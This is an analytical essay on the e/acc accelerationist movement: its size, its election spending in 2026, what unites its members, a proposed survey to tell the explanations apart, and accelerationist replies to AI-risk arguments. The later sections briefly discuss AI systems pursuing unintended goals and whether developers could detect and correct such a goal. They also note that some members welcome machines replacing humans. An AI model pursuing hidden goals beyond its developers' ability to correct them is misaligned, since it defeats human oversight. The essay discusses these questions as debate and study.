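Verdon's follower count is a poor measure of how many people belong to the movement. Critics and journalists follow him too, some accounts aren't run by real people, and people can agree with him without following him. The count shows only that he had a sizeable audience when *Forbes* revealed his name.

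The 15% in the table comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI. In December 2023 he wrote that surveys showed "perhaps roughly 15%" of people with the e/acc label accepted a future in which AI killed all humans. He is a severe critic of e/acc, but he probably didn't exaggerate the number on purpose, because he was using it to defend most of the movement's supporters. He thought they wanted people to survive and hadn't thought such scenarios through.

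But the surveys he meant haven't turned up, so we can't check how many people answered or what they were asked. If they were Twitter polls, chance could have affected the results a lot. In a random sample of 100 people, a result of 15% would be compatible with a true share of about 8% to 22%, and Twitter polls don't use random samples. Some people in a movement that began partly as a joke might also choose the most shocking answer for fun.

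The wording would matter even more, because someone might say yes to "It would be acceptable if our descendants were machines" and no to "It would be acceptable if an AI killed everyone next year". Mowshowitz's figure is some evidence that human extinction was a minority position among people with the label in 2023. We can't tell from it whether the minority was 5% or 30%, and it doesn't cover the much larger group who want faster AI but don't use the label.

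### Katja Grace's argument that e/acc barely exists

Katja Grace, an AI researcher best known for surveying other researchers, doubts that there is much of an e/acc movement. In 2026 she watched *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers and promise of AI that gives substantial screen time to optimists, perhaps most of all to Verdon. Soon afterwards, she and someone else discussed who should represent e/acc in another documentary, and she began to wonder why people treat e/acc as the main alternative to AI safety.

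Grace could think of very few notable members. The three or so supporters she had spoken to each had their own unusual views. In some statements, the movement seems to welcome AI because it will be powerful enough to destroy us and better than we are, while in others it treats AI as an ordinary technology that will develop slowly enough to be safe. She couldn't find a shared worldview, and she wasn't sure members even talked to one another.

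Grace suspects that other people make e/acc seem more solid than it is. Its opponents give it cultural weight because they find it so upsetting that they keep thinking about it. Journalists want to hear from someone who disagrees with AI safety, and a colourful movement with a manifesto is easy to find. Trolls adopt the label because it makes them good villains. Grace thinks the more substantial opposition may be people who are much less interesting to interview, such as an OpenAI employee who has heard a little about AI risk, finds the subject annoying and dismisses it as crazy without much thought.

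Her account explains Verdon's appearance in the documentary fairly well. If filmmakers go looking for a second side to the debate, they will include the founder of e/acc however many supporters he has, so his screen time is weak evidence of a large following.

Verdon's other appearances are slightly stronger evidence. His Manifold interview with Steve Hsu came more than four years after the movement began, and Hsu was interested in Verdon's ideas himself and wasn't trying to balance a story. Still, the interview shows that Verdon has kept an audience, which isn't the same as having members.

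Some people who replied to Grace agreed with her. One said that London's large e/acc meet-ups had stopped, although smaller ones continued under other names. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that e/acc had once been a group people could join. It also fits the writer Alexey Guzey's prediction, made in late 2023, that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024.

In another reply, a supporter inspired by Jezos said that e/acc seems not to exist because it is decentralised, and that many members he knew on X had vastly different beliefs and didn't always use the label. He accepted much of what Grace said about the lack of a common doctrine, and disputed only her suspicion that hardly any members know one another. Someone inside the movement can judge that better than someone who has met three members.

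A movement can be real even if its members disagree. As Grace points out, AI safety includes both people who want to stop AI and people who want Anthropic to take over the world as fast as possible. But AI safety has research institutes, conferences and salaried jobs, which keep it going when people disagree. E/acc has had very little like that. Its supporters can post on Twitter, start companies or invest in them, but people who have never heard of e/acc do all these things too.

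Grace's argument is more convincing about e/acc in 2026 than in 2023, when well-known investors and company founders were putting the label in their profiles. Even if she is right that the label never had much of a following, people who want faster AI could still be numerous or powerful. Several of them have spent a great deal of money on American elections.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

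The main political fund on this side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) describes its backers as people pushing for rapid AI development, and reports that the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

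Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave the fund $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Andreessen's admiration for the founders of e/acc links the fund to the movement, but people can donate without sharing e/acc's beliefs about the will of the universe. They may expect AI to save lives, or just want their investments to do well.

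The fund's advertising was more conventional still. One of its first two ads praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative". Gold reports that the ad referred to American technology investment and the race to beat China but didn't mention AI directly.

Leading the Future's biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a law that sets safety standards for AI developers. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, while Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost in June 2026, but this was not a clear victory for the accelerationists. Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too.

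It's also unclear whether the money caused the result. Weigel reported in November 2025 that Bores was far behind in the race when the fund first attacked him, and that the attack helped his campaign. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), a critic of the fund notes that it didn't celebrate Bores's defeat and infers that it knew it wasn't responsible. The critic is guessing at the fund's motives, and it may have kept quiet for tactical reasons.

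Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, says that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the fight over Bores.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported had won seats in Congress in November, with two races still undecided at the time. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. Leading the Future had a much higher win rate, but it supported many candidates in safe seats, who would almost certainly have won without its help.

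*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading such records can be. It looks mainly at Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund with a strategy similar to Leading the Future's. Fairshake claimed to have supported the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Leading the Future lost its most expensive general-election contest. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

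AI was probably not the main reason. Democrats did well across the country, and a Republican technology consultant says in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, that the Iran war and its effects at home mattered most to voters. He thought the party's association with "runaway AI" had made matters worse. An exit poll cited by NDTV Profit found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Even if few of them voted on that basis, support for faster AI was not an easy position to run on.

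In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. These figures are limited evidence about accelerationists because most of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose funds had spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee the fund a vote in Congress, either, because some politicians accept help from accelerationists without becoming accelerationists themselves. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the fund's largest beneficiaries, said AI could cure cancer but could also "destroy our kids", and called for federal guardrails. The fund spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

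NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. The investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again. The fund ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

It could still get much of what it wants. A bill to regulate AI would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, as the fund's spokesman pointed out after the election, and the president could veto it. Opponents have to block it at only one of these steps. They need a majority in Congress only to pass a law of their own, such as one that overrides state laws.

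### Accelerationists in government

Accelerationists also gained influence when President Trump returned to office in 2025. Trump made David Sacks his adviser on AI and tried to stop state regulations that might slow the industry. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became another White House adviser on AI. Jim O'Neill, whom The New Atlantis had listed as interested in e/acc, became deputy secretary of health.

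Their appointments don't show that e/acc took over the White House, because officials can also want fewer rules if they distrust regulation or fear China. Republicans held both views before e/acc existed. In November 2025, Sacks defended AI spending with an economic argument that could apply equally to housing or oil, warning that a reversal could cause a recession.

This kind of accelerationism has more power than the label ever had, but it has opponents within the Republican Party. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser represented Big Tech. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia criticised the AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

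Sacks doesn't seem to have changed his mind. McHugh and colleagues report that the day after the November elections, he was still worried that the top AI companies would capture their regulators.

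## What holds accelerationists together

People who want AI sooner disagree about whether humanity should survive it, and those who use the e/acc label seem to include about as many left-wingers as right-wingers. They may take the same side because they share a programme, enjoy disruption, dislike the same people or expect to make money. More than one of these could be true of the same person, but each leads us to expect something different about the group:

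| What they share | Who would join | What they would agree on | Why they would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programme | People who already believed in growth and free markets | Policies, and roughly the reasons for them | Evidence that the policies don't work |
| A wish for disruption | People who feel that society has pushed them aside | That the existing order should go, whatever replaces it | A respected place in the existing order |
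| An opponent | People who resent AI safety advocates or critics of the technology industry | Whom they dislike, and perhaps little else | The opponent loses influence |
| Material interests | Investors, founders and employees with shares | Rules that affect their income | A restriction on AI would make them richer |

### A common programme

Accelerationists could agree that AI developers shouldn't have to wait for permission without sharing a philosophy. One might care about thermodynamics and another about cancer, just as birdwatchers and homeowners can campaign against the same motorway for different reasons.

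Tan, Verdon and Buterin all accept that technology should advance faster, but each has his own idea of which technology, how fast and for whose benefit. The philosopher John Rawls described a similar pattern in views of justice. Nearly everyone accepts the general concept, but people have rival conceptions of it, which are detailed accounts of what justice requires. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) applies Rawls's distinction to AI safety.

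Accelerationists agree on very little once we ask for details. Verdon has called e/acc a "meta philosophy", and its supporters urge people to build things without saying which, so a family and a spaceship both count. Buterin, who shares much of the movement's impatience, would let international bodies switch off most of the world's AI hardware in an emergency. Verdon used to favour pure decentralisation and now wants a balance, yet he is still the movement's best-known member. Members also disagree about whether humans should survive, and if a programme held e/acc together, we would expect a disagreement that large to have split them.

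The "progress" movement would have plenty to do even if nobody opposed it, but it is much less clear what e/acc's members would do together if everyone stopped worrying about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped to start the progress movement in 2019, when they called for a new science of how living standards improve. Its supporters want more housing, cleaner energy and better ways of funding research. A think tank called the Institute for Progress has worked with America's National Science Foundation on improving research funding.

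The donors who fund accelerationist election campaigns do have a programme. They want one set of light national rules to override US state laws. But a donor can support that without caring about e/acc, and many e/acc supporters live outside the United States, where those laws don't apply.

### A common wish for disruption

Researchers who study extremism use the word "accelerationism" for something different. GNET's *Accelerationism* (2024), published by a research network led from King's College London, defines it as an umbrella term for many philosophies that promote disruption to hasten the collapse of liberal democratic society. It uses "militant accelerationism" only for people who use violence to bring about that collapse. Its main example is the Active Club Network, a collection of neofascist groups whose members train for a race war.

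The definition fits the Active Clubs, whose members think society is beyond repair and want a conflict that will destroy it. But sharing a name with them is not enough reason to apply the definition to AI accelerationists. Someone who wants AI to replace radiologists favours disruption, but she may be happy with elections and courts.

In Silicon Valley, "disruption" means a new company taking customers from an old one with a cheaper or better product. A founder who wants to disrupt the taxi industry still relies on the state to enforce contracts and protect his shares. Nadia Asparouhova argues in The New Atlantis that the tech industry has also become less fond of the word. In the 2010s, founders talked about disruption and moving fast and breaking things, often without understanding the industries they were trying to change. She thinks the people who now talk about progress and acceleration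 are more likely to consult experts and work with officials.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the 'Post-Labor' Dystopia* extends the extremism researchers' idea to AI. It claims that accelerationists on the left and right want to replace liberal democracy with a totalitarian order, and repeats the label "Tech-Fascists" for those in Silicon Valley. This is much too sweeping, since Tan calls himself a moderate Democrat and Buterin's model society is Switzerland.

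After the 2016 election, some people in the technology industry turned to Nick Land and to a blogger called Mencius Moldbug, who argued that liberal democracy had become a bureaucratic oligarchy and that monarchy would be better. These people wanted to replace the political system. Asparouhova treats them as a separate faction from e/acc, but there is some overlap. The founders of e/acc also borrowed from Land, and some people may well belong to both factions.

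In their writing, the founders of e/acc praise variance and distrust central control. But they also promise growth, value the order that companies and states create, and want civilisation to survive and reach other stars, which would require power stations that keep working for a very long time. They mostly accept upheaval for the sake of growth, rather than wanting it for itself.

Followers may not share the founders' reasons. Some people might join a movement that promises growth because they would enjoy the destruction it could cause, and psychologists have a way to measure that desire.

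### What the need-for-chaos scale measures

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, define the need for chaos as a wish to tear down the existing order and start afresh. They think people develop this wish, rather than being born with it, when they want to dominate others and feel that society has denied them the status they deserve. Someone who can't gain status within the existing order may prefer to destroy it.

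The researchers wrote eleven statements, tested them on 1,004 American adults and kept the seven that best measured a single attitude. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Most people disagree with nearly all of them, and the average score in that first survey was about 2.

The researchers then used the scale in eight American surveys, with 10,921 participants in all, between 2018 and 2022. People who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher on need for chaos were about 10 points more willing, on a 100-point scale, to share hostile political rumours. Ordinary partisans preferred rumours about the other party, but people with a strong need for chaos would share rumours about either, including their own. They tended to say they wanted to mobilise others against groups they disliked, or to amuse their friends. They were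 less likely to say they had picked a rumour because it was close to the truth.

The surveys also supported the theory about status. Need for chaos was highest among people who would take big risks to gain status and who also felt lonely or put themselves near the bottom of society. Of the four kinds of status worry that Petersen and colleagues compared, the fear of losing one's own place had the strongest link to need for chaos. These are correlations, so they can't establish that losing status causes the need for chaos. The need for chaos could also cause some of the loneliness, because people who want to burn everything down may find it harder to keep friends.

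Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, gave the same seven statements to 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and grouped them by their pattern of answers. In every country, most people fell into a "low chaos" group. Two much smaller groups were more sympathetic to destruction, for what seem to be different reasons. The table gives each group's average answer, from 1 to 7:

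| Statement, in short | Low chaos | Rebuilders | High chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy natural disasters in foreign countries | 1.2 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| I fantasise about a disaster that leaves a few people to start again | 1.3 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| I think of our institutions and want to let them burn | 1.8 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Our institutions are past fixing and we should start over | 2.3 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
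| I need chaos around me or I get bored | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Share of Americans in the group | 69% | 10% | 5% |

The remaining 17% of Americans gave answers near the middle on everything. In the United States and Britain, people in this group also tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously.

If accelerationists resemble either of the smaller groups, it is probably the rebuilders, who don't want to destroy beautiful things but doubt that our institutions can be fixed. Even the rebuilders' highest average is only 4.4, where 4 is the neutral answer. The two smaller groups may also be less distinct than they seem. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, tested a translation of the scale on 817 people and found that enjoying destruction and seeking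 chaos in order to rebuild were separate attitudes, but that people who had one tended to have the other.

Nobody seems to have measured the need for chaos among AI accelerationists. The nearest evidence is a survey of 1,600 Americans in early 2025, which Young and Arceneaux describe in *A need for chaos powers some Americans’ support for Elon Musk*. People with a higher need for chaos trusted Musk more, and also DOGE, the government body he advised, which was then dismissing large numbers of federal workers. This was still true when the researchers controlled for party, ideology and education.

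But people can trust Musk without wanting faster AI. Two years before the survey, Musk had signed the letter calling for a pause, and DOGE was best known for cutting budgets. Young and Arceneaux also found the highest scores among people who pay the least attention to politics. That doesn't fit e/acc's founders well, since they spent their nights debating the future of civilisation on Twitter.

The demographics of people who score highly don't settle the matter either. Men and younger people are more likely to be rebuilders, which seems to fit the movement. But people with higher education are less likely to be rebuilders, and many of e/acc's early members were engineers at large technology companies. In Arceneaux and colleagues' model, an American millennial man had about a 21% chance of being a rebuilder without higher education and a 6% chance with it.

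A strong need for chaos could be far more common among accelerationists than among other people and still not be what holds them together. Suppose someone did run the study and found that people in the high-chaos group were five times as likely as everyone else to be accelerationists. That group is only 5% of Americans, so for every 25 accelerationists in it there would be 95 outside it. About four-fifths of accelerationists would have no strong need for chaos.

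### A common opponent

Asparouhova wrote that even if e/acc isn't sure what it is for, "it does know what it's against". She named AI safety and effective altruism as its chief adversaries. But she didn't think this quarrel could explain why e/acc appealed to so many people who don't work on AI. She traced that appeal to the public's turn against the technology industry in the 2010s.

Until about 2016, people in the tech industry were used to being admired. Then critics began to blame their products for political conflict, loneliness and Donald Trump's election, and friends and relatives asked them awkward questions about their employers. Some tech workers decided the critics were right. Tristan Harris, who had worked at Google, became a well-known campaigner against the harms of social media. Others were ashamed of their jobs but didn't know what to do about it.

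By his own account, Verdon spent three years working on machine learning at a large company and left in disgust at colleagues who cared more about status than about making things. He sold his car, moved in with his parents, took out a loan to start a company and bought $100,000 worth of processors for it. He later said that a "mind virus" in big technology companies was making engineers hate themselves, and that he had wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

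The "builder", someone who takes a risk to make something difficult, is central to how members of e/acc see themselves. The opposite is the "wagie", who works for a salary at a big company and avoids attention. Daniel Bashir, an engineer who helps edit a magazine about AI, told Santiago Cortés that the most committed supporters tie their identities very strongly to being builders or founders. Cortés also quotes the media theorist Ruby Justice Thelot, who thinks labels like e/acc attract people in technology because they offer a sense of doing good and "a common enemy".

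An enemy only unites people who have something to defend, and for many members of e/acc that seems to be their pride in their work. This pride is also a reason to doubt that they have a need for chaos, even though engineers who have lost the public's respect might seem especially likely to have one. Petersen and colleagues distinguish two routes to status: prestige, which people earn by being good at something, and dominance, which they get by making others afraid. The need for chaos is linked to dominance, but builders want prestige, which requires a world that can admire what they build.

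Zvi Mowshowitz thinks e/acc is effective altruism turned upside down. He calls it the "Waluigi" to effective altruism's Luigi, after the villainous double of a hero in Nintendo's video games. The comparison explains the movement's name and its contempt for charity, but it doesn't explain the views the two movements share as well. Many effective altruists agree with the founders of e/acc that a mind needn't consist of living cells to matter. Mowshowitz himself points out that nearly everyone he knows who fears an AI catastrophe is enthusiastic about nuclear power and most other technologies. If e/acc were a real inversion of their views, it would oppose nuclear power. E/acc has made enemies of these people even though it agrees with them about almost everything except AI.

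Some of the people who replied to Katja Grace's doubts about the movement in 2026 suggested a different enemy. One saw e/acc as a product of right-wing frustration with "moralizing woke politics", which had made it fashionable to seem amoral. This reader thought most members were already political rivals of the left and instinctively took the opposite position when they first heard left-wingers talk about AI. Another reader thought e/acc was a backlash against AI safety itself, by people with little interest in forming a coherent worldview.

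Both were guessing from the outside, but the second guess fits the evidence better. The informal poll of e/acc's supporters found as many on the left as on the right, and Verdon described left against right as "the previous culture war". If e/acc were mainly a revolt against the left, we would also expect its members to argue more with left-wing critics of AI such as Timnit Gebru, and less with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Those left-wing critics tend to write about discrimination, working conditions and the power of large companies, and many of them think talk of extinction is a distraction. Still, a good deal of the moralising that hurt engineers in the 2010s did come from the left, and Andreessen's list of enemies includes "tech ethics" and "sustainability", so the first guess may be right about some of the investors.

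The movement's timing supports the idea that a common opponent holds accelerationists together. E/acc was obscure until the spring of 2023, when prominent researchers called for a pause, and then it grew quickly. Mowshowitz thought its supporters became much more hostile after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman that November, which many of them blamed on effective altruists. By 2026 the White House was itself fighting AI regulation, and the e/acc label had largely gone out of fashion, as we would expect if its supporters had united against an opponent that now looked weaker. But ChatGPT also made AI exciting to the general public in 2023, which could explain the growth, and the label might have gone out of fashion without any political change.

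GNET's researchers observed the same process in a far nastier setting, among Active Clubs on the messaging app Telegram. The clubs constantly share news about anti-fascist activists, and the researchers found that posts from a channel devoted to a lawsuit against one such activist linked many of the clubs. Keeping watch on an enemy reminded members why they belonged and made a future conflict seem inevitable. Groups that aren't violent, such as football supporters, can bond in the same way. When accelerationists share a "doomer's" most embarrassing remark, they are probably strengthening their own friendships as well as making a point about AI.

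### The idea that both sides belong to one family

The philosopher Émile Torres argues that accelerationists and AI safety advocates belong to the same ideological movement. Both groups expect AGI to transform the human condition and hope for a vast civilisation in space, but they disagree about how dangerous getting there will be. Torres and Timnit Gebru call the movement TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to escape their biological limits, and longtermism is roughly the view that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now. The communities associated with these seven ideologies overlap a great deal.

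Torres and Gebru also trace the family back to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was indeed a leading eugenicist. But someone can worry that AI will kill people without having any opinion about Huxley. Bristow and colleagues report that defenders of AI safety reply that this critique lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. Critics who use the acronym accept that nobody knows how many AI developers hold these views.

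The idea of a family quarrel is more convincing than the argument about eugenics. Yudkowsky remarked in 2023 that he and Verdon didn't seem to disagree about what would happen, only about whether it would be good. One of Verdon's defenders thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood Verdon's view, because Verdon trusts markets to keep AI friendly and so doesn't expect it to kill anyone. Yet the same defender repeated a description of the dispute as "transhumanist infighting". The founders of e/acc prefer to call themselves post-humanists because they think intelligence will have to leave the human body altogether, but outsiders could easily miss the difference.

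However, something that accelerationists share with their opponents can't explain why they became accelerationists. Torres's account helps explain why the founders of e/acc argue so much with AI safety advocates and so little with groups such as trade unions. It doesn't apply to accelerationists who never shared that common background, since someone like JD Vance can want America to beat China without hoping for an interstellar civilisation.

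### Common material interests

Many of the best-known accelerationists would make money from faster AI. Andreessen invests in it, Verdon's company designs chips for it, and the president of OpenAI helped pay for the campaign against state regulation. The timing is also consistent with a financial motive, since investment in start-ups fell sharply from its peak in 2022 and AI soon became the industry's best hope of recovery.

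People can make this argument without accusing anyone of lying. An investor who puts her savings into AI will meet others who have done the same, hear good arguments for it every day, and have little reason to look for bad news. Her belief that AI will save lives can be sincere, even though she might have been more sceptical if she had invested in something else.

If accelerationists' views follow from their interests, they should disagree where those interests differ. A chip maker gains from selling chips to China, while an American company that competes with Chinese AI developers would prefer that they not get those chips. Start-ups should object to licences more than large companies do, and we can expect some accelerationists to support regulation if it would keep out their competitors.

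Having money in AI doesn't reliably predict which side a person will take. People who warn about AI can have a financial interest too. Bristow and colleagues list several ways in which talk of extinction can benefit AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which impresses investors and recruits, and it may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The head of an AI company could profit from either warning about AI or dismissing the warnings. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI own shares that faster AI progress would make more valuable, but some of them are very worried about that progress.

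Money is an even worse explanation for ordinary supporters. Suppose a member of a pro-AI forum has $20,000 in an index fund, with a tenth of it in AI companies. If a law favorable to AI raised those companies' share prices by a fifth, he would gain $400. He is unlikely to spend his evenings arguing with strangers for that. He may have a stronger personal reason to want faster AI progress, such as an illness that doctors can't yet cure, but millions of people with the same reason have never heard of accelerationism.

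Material interests probably explain the lobbying and campaign donations better than they explain why people adopted the e/acc label. Pride and a common opponent seem to have been stronger reasons for adopting it, as people often gained nothing from the label except companionship. This judgement is based on essays, tweets and a few informal polls, since nobody seems to have compared accelerationists' opinions with their finances or their feelings about effective altruists.

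### A survey that could tell the explanations apart

Researchers could improve much on the existing evidence with a single well-designed survey. They would need a random sample of accounts that displayed the e/acc label in 2023, including people who have since removed it. They should also recruit members of pro-AI forums and donors to accelerationist campaigns, because different things may hold each of these groups together. For comparison, they would need AI safety advocates, and engineers from the same companies who belong to neither side. Otherwise, they might find that accelerationists are competitive and dislike paperwork without noticing that their colleagues share these traits.

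To look for a common programme, researchers could ask roughly twenty specific questions about policy and values. Bristow and colleagues list disagreements that would be a good start, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most paid work and whether freely available models are dangerous. The researchers could then calculate how often two randomly chosen accelerationists give the same answer. If 90% of accelerationists answer yes to a question, two of them will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they are evenly divided, two of them will agree only half the time. Accelerationists with a common programme should agree with one another much more often than with the engineers they work alongside, and on more than whether to regulate AI.

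To measure the wish for disruption, the researchers could use the need-for-chaos scale and score the enjoyment of destruction separately from the wish to rebuild. They should include the two statements in favour of order that Petersen and colleagues added later, which help identify people who agree with every statement. They could also ask respondents to imagine that AI cures most diseases and doubles everyone's income, but leaves governments, companies and daily life much as they are. This should delight people who only tolerate upheaval and slightly disappoint those who want it for its own sake.

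An experiment would be the best way to test whether a common opponent unites accelerationists. Researchers could describe a plan that accelerationists would normally like, such as faster permits for nuclear power stations, to 600 people who use the label. A third would hear nothing about who supports the plan, a third would hear that effective altruists do, and a third would hear that left-wing campaigners do. If support fell only in the second group, the opponent would be effective altruism. If it fell only in the third, the result would support the readers who blamed left-wing moralising. With 200 people in each group, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance. The researchers should choose a plan that some effective altruists and some left-wing campaigners really have supported, so that they don't have to lie to participants.

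To test the role of material interests, researchers would need to ask respondents how much of their pay and savings depends on AI. They could then ask whether respondents would support a licensing law that slowed AI down but protected their own company from new competitors. An accelerationist who objects on principle to slowing AI should oppose the law even though their company would benefit.

The hardest thing to find out is why people leave the movement. If researchers ask them afterwards, most will say that they thought carefully and changed their minds, and few will say that they left because the label no longer impressed anyone. Researchers would learn more by interviewing the same people again after a year or two and comparing those who left with those who stayed. They could then check each person's earlier answers to see whether those who left had since sold their shares in AI companies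 or stopped being angry with effective altruists. Because the movement began partly as a joke, interviewers should end by asking whether the person answered seriously.

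## How accelerationists answer arguments about AI risk

Accelerationists who reject the argument about AI risk reject different parts of it. Some think AI will stay fairly weak for a long time. Others expect it to overtake humans soon and welcome this. Still others mainly distrust the people who would enforce a slowdown. Events could prove the first group wrong, but no experiment can settle the dispute with the second group, which is about whether it would be sad if machines replaced us.

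| Reply | Claim they reject | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't be that capable soon | Developers may soon build systems that outdo people at planning, research and persuasion | Fact |
| Capable minds will be benign, or will have no goals at all | Such a system could pursue something nobody intended | Mostly fact |
| Markets and rival AIs will contain a bad one | People might be unable to correct the mistake | Fact, and trust in competition |
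| The cure is worse than the disease | Slowing down would leave us better off | Trust, and fact |
| Replacement would be no loss | The end of humanity would be a disaster | Value |

### What each reply depends on

One supporter of e/acc compared today's AI rules to a Victorian agency for nuclear safety, which would have had no reactors to inspect. In *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer who leans towards e/acc in practice similarly compares worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A commenter answered that if astronomers gave a comet a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years, nobody would wait to act until it was about to hit. Which comparison fits AI better depends on how far away the danger is, how long preparation takes, and whether we would get a clear warning.

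Marc Andreessen argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI doesn't want anything. He writes that it is mathematics and code, and will no more come to life than your toaster will. But the argument about AI risk requires only that a system act as if it had a goal. A chess program does this when it captures pieces to win a game, though it isn't alive.

Other accelerationists expect AI to have goals and expect those goals to be good. In December 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that he and Guillaume Verdon seemed to differ only about whether the outcome was good. He also said that for a disagreement to be factual, someone would have to predict that AIs of almost any design will care about other minds for their own sake, and promise to back off if convinced that this was false. A reader replied that this was pretty much what he believed, with some caveats. The reader and Yudkowsky could have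 a useful argument because each could say what would change his mind.

Verdon trusts competition, so he wants as many people as possible to have AI. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), an interview with him, asks whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American right to bear arms. A gun is useful for self-defence because it fires where its owner points it, but Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, objects that nobody will have a superintelligence on their side unless researchers solve some very hard technical problems. If he is right, giving superintelligence to more people wouldn't protect anyone.

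*AI is easy to control* (2023), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, makes a better argument that people could correct a bad AI. Belrose and Pope point out that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, and can put it through the same situation thousands of times. Nobody can do that to an employee. The argument's weakness is that developers can read the numbers without understanding them, and if they don't know that a system has a bad goal, they won't know what to change.

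People who think measures against AI risk would do more harm than the risk itself often accept that there is some risk. Another defender of e/acc says its supporters fear a rogue machine less than they fear political opponents who might use AI to stay in power forever, and would happily double the first risk to halve the second. Suppose the chance of a machine catastrophe is 1% and the chance of a permanent tyranny is 20%. The trade changes these to 2% and 10%, so the total falls from 21% to 12%. But if the chances start at 20% and 10%, the total rises from 30% to 45%. The disagreement is therefore about these probabilities, which nobody knows, as well as about whom to trust.

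The first twenty minutes or so of Manifold's interview with Verdon are about "hyperstition", a word from Nick Land's circle for a fiction that makes itself true. Applied to AI, the idea is that talking about doom may help cause it. This could happen in a fairly ordinary way, since chatbots learn from what people write, including a great many stories about murderous machines. But if a few frightening stories could make an AI dangerous, the people who wrote them were right to worry about AI.

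### Hotz against Yudkowsky

George Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, debated Yudkowsky on YouTube for ninety minutes on 15 August 2023. Dwarkesh Patel moderated. Hotz began by accepting that an AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent machine could have any goal. He later said that AI might surpass people at every task, perhaps in ten years or perhaps in fifty. But he denied that an AI could improve itself overnight in a data centre and then kill everyone with microscopic robots.

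Yudkowsky answered that the speed didn't matter much, because humanity would lose to any AI that got far enough ahead, however long it took. Hotz thought speed mattered a great deal, because a slow rise would give people time to solve the problem and let politicians see when to act. Yudkowsky replied that he had met the people working on the problem and that they weren't going to solve it in time. Hotz kept treating the sudden explosion as necessary to Yudkowsky's argument, though Yudkowsky repeatedly told him it wasn't.

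The next day, Hotz gave numbers for his view in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), a post under his online name. He estimates that all the world's machines have 2 zettaflops of computing power and all its human brains have 160,000. (A zettaflop is a billion trillion calculations a second.) The machines' computing power would have to double about sixteen times to match the brains. He thinks it doubles every four years, which would take about 65 years. If it doubled every year, it would take about sixteen years, and companies have since spent enormous sums on AI chips.

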